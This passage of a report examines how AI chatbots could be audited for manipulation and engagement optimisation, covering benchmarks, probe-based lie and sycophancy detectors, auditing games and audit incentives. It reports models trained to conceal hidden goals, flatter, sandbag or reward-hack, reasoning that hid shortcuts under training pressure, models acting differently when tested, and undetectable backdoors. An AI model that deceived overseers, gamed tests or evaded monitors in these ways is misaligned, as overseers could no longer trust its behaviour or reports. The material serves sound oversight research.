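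Kran and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune their models on DarkBench. That might reduce the behaviours, but a good score would then show only that the model had learned those prompts.

OpenAI has published a test of whether its models follow its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec. OpenAI's GPT‑5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. In March 2026 GPT‑4o scored 72 per cent, o3 80, GPT‑5 Instant 82, GPT‑5 Thinking 89, GPT‑5.3 Instant 84 and GPT‑5.4 Thinking 87.

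These scores cover the whole document, including instructions about formatting, so GPT‑5.4's score does not mean it manipulated people 13 per cent of the time. The test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. A model that passed three independent tests of the rule against upselling could still have a true failure rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Guo and Wolfe say the absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously", partly because they do not reflect how often each situation arises. They also chose simple, everyday scenarios over adversarial ones.

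Publishing the test was still useful, because outsiders can now examine how OpenAI interprets its own rules. But the test does not give outsiders independent verification, because OpenAI wrote the rules, the questions and the grading instructions, and supplied the grader.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that training on thumbs-up ratings has made a model slightly too eager to prolong conversations. In the earlier calculation, a small weight on engagement pull shifted the chosen answers by 0.25 standard deviations. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two models, the auditor needs about this many answers from each:

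n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.25, n is about 250. If half the variation in the auditor's scores were random error by the judges, n would double to about 500, which is still affordable even with human judges.

Finding the right comparison is harder. The auditor needs a second model that went through the same training without the thumbs-up signal, and only the developer could make one. Meta's researchers had such models when they changed only the weight on hearts. An outsider might compare the suspect model with its predecessor, but a typical update changes many things at once, as OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did in April 2025. A rival's model would differ in almost every way. The outsider could show that one model prolongs conversations more than another, but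 not that a particular reward caused the difference.

Tests can also miss rare manipulation. If a fraction p of conversations are manipulative, the chance of finding none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n limit given earlier comes from setting this chance equal to 0.05. After 10,000 tests that find no manipulation, the limit still allows a rate of about 3 in 10,000.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each held one conversation a week, that rate would put the upper limit at 360,000 manipulative conversations a week, though the true number could be zero. If the judge recognised only 70 per cent of manipulative conversations, the limit would rise to about 510,000. Even with a perfect judge, bringing the limit below 1,000 would take 3.6 million clean tests.

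The calculation also holds only if the tests represent real use. The simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment harmed only the 2 per cent of users who would reward it. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 200 with such users, but a set of prompts written by researchers might include none.

Developers can get closer to a representative sample because they have the real conversations. In its safety report on GPT‑5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes taking conversations with an earlier model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the final reply to each. An automated system then labelled the replies for safety-relevant behaviour. OpenAI could use the same method to look for manipulation. But the earlier turns all come from conversations with the old model, so the method would miss pressure that the new model builds up over several turns.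 OpenAI also warns that usage changes over time and that past conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully.

### What short tests miss

Most of the available results describe short conversations with models that developers have since superseded.

| Study | Date | Newest models or products tested | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | February 2025 | GPT‑4o | At least ten turns |
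| Kran and colleagues | March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT‑4o | One reply |
| De Freitas and colleagues | August 2025 | Six companion apps | Four exchanges and a goodbye |
| Guo and Wolfe | March 2026 | GPT‑5.4 Thinking | One reply to a short conversation |
| Wu and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT‑5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, Grok 4.1 Fast | One reply |
| Maier and colleagues | May 2026 | Qwen3.6 | One reply |
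| Akbulut and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | At least five exchanges |

None of these results covers the leading models of December 2026, and old scores may not apply to them. A score may not even hold for a model that keeps the same name. Maier and colleagues found that GPT‑4o favoured the sponsored flight less often than they expected from the original paper, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name. Progress is also hard to track between reports. In its August update on GPT‑5.6, OpenAI says that scores from earlier safety reports are generally not directly comparable, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

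Tests can also miss manipulation that depends on memory. An assistant that remembers a user's worries, spending and habits can tailor its influence in ways that it cannot with a stranger. Shi and colleagues point out that memory and long dialogue let small nudges build up. Good experimental practice tends to remove these effects. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, used new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats could not affect the results. Tests can also leave out system prompts. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private ones used in commercial products, so their scores describe the underlying models more than the services people use.

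Some harms might also appear only after months, such as growing dependence on the assistant or gradually losing confidence in one's own judgement. None of these studies followed people for that long, and Sabour and colleagues leave long-term effects to future research. A suitable trial would randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and track their spending, friendships and wellbeing for perhaps a year. Developers already run live experiments, so they could do this more easily than anyone else. But they could not ethically give people a version they expected to cause harm, and an outside researcher would need the developer's cooperation to compare two versions.

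Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Test prompts are often tidier than real messages, and a booking site that offers exactly two flights is obviously artificial. Training could unintentionally teach a model to be careful in such situations and less careful elsewhere, a risk that OpenAI acknowledges in general terms. Running more of the same tests would not help, because the 3/n calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise. But if a model still recognised it and behaved well only for that reason, its 10,000 clean transcripts could look just like those of a model that never manipulates anyone.

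## Looking inside the model for intent to persuade

Two models can write the same answer for different reasons, and reading more transcripts will not reveal the difference. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Earlier training had given one model that goal, so only its denial was false. The transcripts looked alike, but a classifier that used the numbers inside the models could usually identify the lie.

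An outsider might hope to do the same with the recommendation of a blanket, and find out whether it was meant to help the user sleep or to increase somebody's sales. For a closed model, that depends on how much access the developer allows. It also depends on whether anything in the model's internal numbers can properly be called intent.

### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token in a conversation, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which later layers use to work out what comes next. These numbers are the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them, in four steps:

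1. Collect conversations and label them, for example as persuasive or not.
2. Run each one through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Find the weights that best separate the two groups.
4. Use those weights to score new text.

The score is a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only three activations, and training gave w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.2. For a reply with activations (2, 1, −1), w·h is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Adding b gives 0.6, so p is about 0.65. For a reply with activations (−1, 2, 0), w·h + b is −2.0, so p is about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag the first reply and pass the second. A lower threshold would catch more persuasion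 but also raise more false alarms.

Probes can work with very few examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. This matters because a developer may have thousands of ordinary conversations but only a handful of confirmed manipulative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes under similar conditions in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam and dishonest answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With one to ten dishonest examples, training on all 340 honest ones, rather than only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.055 on average. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that detecting it does not guarantee success with subtler misbehaviour.

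According to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a high accuracy score indicates that the activations contain information that predicts the behaviour. But the model may not be using that information to produce the behaviour.

### Persuasion in the text and persuasion as an aim

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama‑3.2‑3B, a small Meta model. GPT‑4o wrote the training data, about 100 conversations for each label, in which one speaker tried to persuade another. One probe predicted whether the attempt succeeded. Another predicted whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more each predicted whether the listener was high or low on one of the "Big Five" personality traits.

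They then tried the probes on two other collections of conversations. On dialogues written by GPT models, the probe for success reached a perfect AUROC at the second-last turn, about when the listeners in those dialogues made up their minds. On real conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity, the probe did best around turns 8 to 12 of roughly 20, when people tended to say whether they would donate, and did worse when later turns were included. In one failed appeal, its estimate of success fell sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that" and rose again at "Have a nice day!"

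Prompting the same Llama model directly gave peaks at about the same turns but took much longer to run. For personality, no method was consistently best. The strategy results are hard to judge because GPT‑4 and a human annotator often labelled a speaker's strategy differently (Cohen's kappa was 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

The probes showed that activations can track persuasion from turn to turn, but they did not measure anyone's intent. Humans or GPT models had written the text, and Llama only processed it. The main probe detected a listener in the text being persuaded, and it might respond in the same way to a doctor who talks a patient into a necessary operation and a salesman who talks him into an unnecessary one. An assistant can also persuade someone without intending to, or try to and fail.

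To detect intent to persuade, a probe would have to read the assistant's own activations while the assistant writes. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect their method to be most useful in that setting, but they did not test it there. The probe would also need training examples labelled by what the assistant was trying to do, and nobody has a reliable way to produce them.

### Directions for sycophancy

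Sycophancy is easier to label, at least in one form. Researchers ask a factual question, let the model answer correctly, and then object. The model either gives in or holds firm. They can then find a direction without fitting a classifier at all, by subtracting one average from another:

v = average activations when it gives in − average activations when it holds firm

If new activations point strongly along v, the model may be about to give in. Researchers can also add v to the activations and see whether the model gives in more often, a test called steering.

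Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind for character traits such as sycophancy. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) already treats them as a standard baseline. How well a direction works depends on the examples used to find it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three sycophancy directions, one of which came from replies with a short phrase added, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." Steering with that one made the model give in most reliably and kept its text the most coherent.

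Chen and colleagues also proposed using persona vectors to flag training data before a model learns from it. A developer would run each candidate example through the model, measure how far the activations point along the sycophancy direction, and review the examples that score highest. Other researchers have since used similar directions to trace a behaviour to particular training examples. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings could screen the top-rated replies. Such screening might have caught the April 2025 problem before it reached anyone. An auditor could ask for the distribution of scores instead of the conversations, to avoid exposing what users had written.

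This works only if the direction exists and represents what its name suggests. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction in either model. It also describes earlier work that found separate directions for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. A screen built from models that gave in on factual questions could therefore miss an assistant that holds firm on facts but calls every user's business plan brilliant.

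### Lie detectors and their false alarms

Research on lying has gone further than research on persuasion. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, the largest such collection so far. In many of them, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. A probe trained on this collection caught 94 per cent of false denials of a hidden goal and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of true denials.

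That false-alarm rate is too high for monitoring ordinary conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contained a lie, a million conversations would produce 940 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. The rate is much less of a problem in an audit that asks a few pointed questions and investigates each alarm.

For this subject, the probes' definition of a lie matters more than their error rates. The probes are meant to detect statements that the model treats as false, for instance because it gives the opposite answer when it isn't pushed to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not aim to detect deceptive intent or statements that are true but misleading. If an assistant praised a sponsored flight accurately but did not mention the sponsor, it would have told no lie for the probes to detect.

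In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to cover omissions. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and added pressure from sources such as a sponsor or an official notice. They then compared what each agent told the user with what it had done, and trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording.

| False alarms allowed, per honest turn | False claims caught | All three kinds caught |
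|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but it missed four-fifths of the deceptive runs at the strictest threshold. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, about 15 per cent of honest runs of that length would trigger one. Only 39 runs were deceptive, and 37 of those contained false claims, so the results provide very little evidence about concealment. The probes were also applied to one model's activations while it processed transcripts that another model had written. Like the persuasion probes, they therefore detected a property of the text rather than of the model that wrote it.

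Some earlier figures were too high. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated a well-known 2025 experiment that had reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. They found a mistake in how the threshold was set, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 per cent. All three work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product of its own to sell.

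They also trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it. One subtly promoted itself, and another gave uncritical praise to people who seemed to work at Anthropic. Two established detectors did no better than guessing on these models. The team's new probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared). Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that their probes work very well in the same setting. This suggests that narrow training data and simple probes partly caused the earlier failure, though neither result is settled.

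### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

A probe detects only what somebody has thought to look for. Auditing games test whether investigators can find a problem without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the way its answers were scored, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

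One technique from that game was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else. In another game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) planted models that deliberately underperformed, and investigators who could only send prompts could not identify them.

Human teams are hard to assemble, and they cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. They made these by training each of 14 behaviours into a version of Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour, and each half was split between a weaker and a stronger method of training the models not to confess. Several of the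 behaviours are closely related to manipulation, including flattery, self-promotion and a hidden goal of having the user become emotionally attached. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the activations helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they reduced it by three or four percentage points. One of these tools steered the target towards honesty, but the target then reported faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

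The investigator reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding just by chatting, because they appeared in ordinary replies. The behaviour of the model that praised only Anthropic researchers was much harder to find. Chatting rarely exposed it, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the target model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue to follow. On the version trained on documents, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

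That second case is more worrying for users. People will notice a model that flatters everybody, as they did with ChatGPT, but the simulated therapist misled only 2 per cent of its patients, and in this it resembled the model with a favoured group. The benchmark may also understate what internal tools can do, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator often ignored or misread good evidence. They expect stronger investigators to do better.

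### What the written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without a probe. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had a weaker model check a stronger one for cheating on coding tasks. The weaker model did far better when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. Cooney and colleagues tested a judge that read the reasoning of lying models. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above any probe they tried, but the comparison favoured the judge because the team had kept only models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

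The evidence is useful only while the reasoning accurately shows what the model is doing, and training can easily change that. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If these figures all describe the same set of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as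 before.

Other developers have reported similar accidents. An auditor who relies on a model's reasoning therefore needs the developer's records to know whether any training signal ever reached that reasoning, since this cannot be determined from the reasoning alone.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when it is candid. Someone who searched the reasoning of the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' study for a plan to exploit people would have found repeated statements of kind intentions instead.

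### Why intent has no answer key

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such examples for strategic deception, meaning an attempt to create a false belief for some purpose.

Researchers compare deception in language models with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, with no thought about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Finding out whether the dog is also trying to influence beliefs takes experiments, such as checking whether it changes tactics when its owner grows sceptical. Researchers would have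 to vary a language model's situation in the same way, which most published test sets do not do. Asking a model to play a liar is no substitute, because it may only be following the instruction to play that role.

An assistant trained on engagement could easily manipulate users without intending to. If replies that open with "before you go" earn more messages, training will make them more common, even if nothing in the model represents the user's loneliness or the company's revenue. A perfect detector of strategic intent would then correctly find none, even though the product manipulates people every day. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy, a related case, from their definition because developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and train it away. That is reasonable for common faults, but it helps less with faults too rare for tests to catch.

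A similar problem arises when a model sincerely holds a harmful view. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe for deceptive intent flagged a deceptive model 96 per cent of the time. It flagged the sincere model (the "fanatic") only 21 per cent of the time, less often than the honest original (33 per cent).

A deception probe that works in one setting may fail in another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) finds that, across 2,000 probes, the wording of the system prompts used to build them accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Probes matched to one kind of deception did much better than any general probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that established lie probes give very uneven results when a model plays a character who denies plain facts. A clean result from a deception probe therefore means little unless the developer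 states which kind of deception the probe has caught before, and under what conditions.

### Behaviours built to escape detection

Better data might solve the problems described so far, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some problems would remain. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In the paper's main construction, the trigger is a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model misbehaves when the input contains a valid signature and otherwise acts exactly like the original. To find an input that exposes the difference, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out in any practical amount of time. For certain simple kinds of model,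 the paper also shows that even someone who can inspect all the weights cannot efficiently detect a backdoor.

A developer running a chat service could in principle hide such a trigger in its own system prompt and switch the behaviour on for chosen users. The result matters for a promise of "never" because it means inspection alone cannot show whether a potentially dishonest developer has kept it. It has little bearing on manipulation that arises by accident, since there is no reason to expect ordinary training on thumbs-up ratings to produce a signature checker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack this cryptographic protection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove a backdoor without first finding it, which may offer a way around the problem.

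### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an assistant has a hidden sales goal. The auditor asks it directly, it denies having one, and a probe raises no alarm. With the error rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues report, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. If the probe instead caught 65 per cent of lies and cleared 65 per cent of honest answers, in line with the balanced accuracy that Cooney and colleagues measured, the chance falls only to 12 per cent. With the figures for the fanatic and the honest original, it rises slightly, to 23 per cent. How much the lack of an alarm should reassure the auditor therefore depends on how often the probe detects this kind of fault in this kind of model.

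A negative finding can support only the claim that a named probe, at a stated threshold and on a described set of conversations, found no sign of behaviours it is known to detect. It does not show that the model has no intent to persuade, let alone that it does not manipulate.

Auditors can make the narrow statement stronger by testing the probe at the same time as the model. The developer would make a copy of the assistant, train it to prolong conversations slightly, and hand over both versions without saying which is which. If the probe flags only the altered copy, that is some evidence that the original doesn't have that fault at that strength. The developer should alter the copy through the kind of training that worries people, such as putting a small weight on live ratings. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that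 emerge more diffusely, so testing the probe only on the easier kind could leave auditors too confident in it.

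## Independent auditors: what they can see and who pays them

A developer might show an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement material it would not share more widely, such as an altered copy of its model or the metrics behind its last launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety claims, based on deep and secure access to information the public does not have. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind that tested a chatbot developer's promise about manipulation or engagement. Audits in other fields, and assessments of AI models for other dangers, give a fair idea of what one would involve.

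### From a promise to a finding

To audit OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," an auditor first has to settle what would break it. A testable version might read, "From 1 January to 30 June, no reward signal, data filter or launch criterion for ChatGPT used session length, or a prediction of session length." Without the phrase "or a prediction of session length," a company could train on predicted session length and truthfully say it never used session length itself. Like OpenAI's statement, this version doesn't cover messages sent or return visits, and the audit report should say so prominently.

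Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders have verified few of companies' specific claims, partly because companies have made few claims specific enough to verify. They also want auditors rather than companies to choose the measures, and to set the passing threshold in writing before seeing any results. Otherwise an auditor who found a session-length metric in three launch documents could decide afterwards that three was few enough to pass.

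The auditor and the company then agree on a contract that lists the systems, documents and staff the auditor may examine, and the company promises not to train on the auditor's test prompts. If the company later refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

The auditor reads the launch records for those six months, interviews the people who made the decisions, and tests the model in conversations. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the final report records any objections the company still has. The public should get at least a summary that states the scope, the auditor's reasoning and level of confidence, and anything the auditor could not examine. A favourable finding may soon be out of date because the company can change the model the following week,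 so the auditor has to return to check what users are getting.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations, and white-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's information about the model, such as code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues also list release checklists, decision records and staff interviews as sources of company information.

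The company can keep all of this under its control. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

| Access | "We do not intend it" | "We do not train for it" | "The model does not do it" | "People are not manipulated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
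| Queries only | No | No | Yes, as an upper limit on the rate in test conversations | Only by adding a trial with human participants |
| Model internals | No | Weak hints | Better searches for rare or hidden behaviour | No |
| Company records and staff | Partly, from memos, product targets and interviews | Yes, from reward signals, data and launch criteria | Partly, from complaints and samples of real conversations | Partly, from the results of live experiments |

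Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what access to a model's internals can add to an audit. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model panders to users' politics. Test conversations that show no pandering cannot rule this out. But if a classifier cannot tell from the model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. This would be stronger evidence, but auditors would rarely find it in a capable assistant, because such an assistant has to keep track of what users say about themselves.

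*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system, because it provides concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. This seems right for claims about behaviour. Meta's repeated goodbyes are a good example, since nothing in its reward weights indicated them.

Training records are better evidence about how a model was trained than the model itself. For example, transcripts cannot show why an assistant prolongs conversations, but a launch document can, if it names session length as the deciding metric.

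Records are also finite, so an auditor can read all of them. Suppose a company made 200 launch decisions in a year and based ten of them on session length. An auditor who read the records of 30 decisions chosen at random would miss all ten about 19 per cent of the time. Reading all 200 would take a few weeks and miss none. In the earlier example, it took 3.6 million clean tests to put an upper bound of 1,000 a week on the number of manipulative conversations.

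However, the company writes the records. A manager who knows that auditors will read the launch document may leave session length out of it but still check that number on a dashboard before the meeting. Auditors can help detect this by separately asking an engineer, an analyst and a product manager which numbers they looked at when they chose a version, then comparing their answers with the document. Lawyers can coach staff, and most employees see only part of the process, but it is harder to keep a false account consistent among twenty people than in one document.

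However, employees cannot disclose an effect they have not noticed. An honest OpenAI engineer could have told an auditor in April 2025 that thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward, but perhaps not that they would produce so much flattery. The auditor has to test the model to find such effects.

### How far auditing has got

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. They say their cost estimates are highly uncertain.

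| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, and the company's own statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
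| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level the auditor largely takes the company's account of its training on trust, so an AAL-1 report on OpenAI's promise would add little to the promise itself. Verifying a promise about training requires at least AAL-2, which they expected to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it.

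Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes such audits. According to The Decoder, it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI plans some pilot audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage describes it as more of a think tank than an auditor.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and even those with greater access rarely had more than a few weeks. Only a few hundred people worked full-time on this kind of assessment, including more than 100 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and smaller teams at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits.

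Evaluators with privileged access have focused on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and on deception by models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to also cover addiction to AI and emotional dependence. They found that companies' own policies cover these risks only partly, and that the main AI safety laws in California and New York do not cover them at all.

The nearest thing to an outside assessment of manipulation came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic, whose tests included sycophancy, reported some degree of it in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. A rival is a useful tester because it has the skill to find faults and little reason to hide them, though it may have reasons to exaggerate them. But Anthropic tested how the models behaved, so it could not tell what OpenAI had rewarded in training. Researchers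 at the UK institute also worked on Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, but these measured how far models can change opinions, not whether a developer had kept its commitments.

An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary US government vetting of advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that the vetting concerns national security risks. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the government to publish the framework behind it. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment of their safety controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and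 sets no date for the auditors to finish. None of the published deadlines mentions manipulation.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter qualifications. Her objection is still valid, because two companies could both keep the pledge while one hired a demanding auditor and the other a lenient one.

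### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outside evaluators, according to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026). Factories in India provide strong evidence about what happens when companies hire their own auditors.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it typically cost to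 take and analyse the samples, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, Duflo and colleagues changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
3. They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
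4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. For particulates, they reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false reports of compliance 80 per cent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts.

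The same incentive problem probably applies to AI. An AI auditor known for leniency would also get more work, and a developer can punish a harsh auditor by denying it access to the next model. The remedy is harder to copy. Repeat readings worked because an engineer can measure the same chimney in the same way ten days later, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a reply manipulates the user. They would seldom disagree about whether a launch document mentions session length.

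Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while AI has a small pool of specialists, many of whom own shares in the companies they would examine. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but nobody has comparable power over a developer that breaks a voluntary promise. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

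Paying auditors from a common fund would be the easiest part to adopt. Brundage and colleagues list as possibilities an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator and payment by insurers, but don't recommend any yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and funding, because companies now choose the vendors who assess them.

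### Two models for auditing manipulation

The EU already requires audits that cover manipulation, though not of chatbots as such. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors can demand data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. The company must publish the report, and if the opinion is not fully positive, it has a month to say what it will do about it or justify doing nothing. The Act also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, so auditors have had to assess manipulation since the first reports, published in late 2024.

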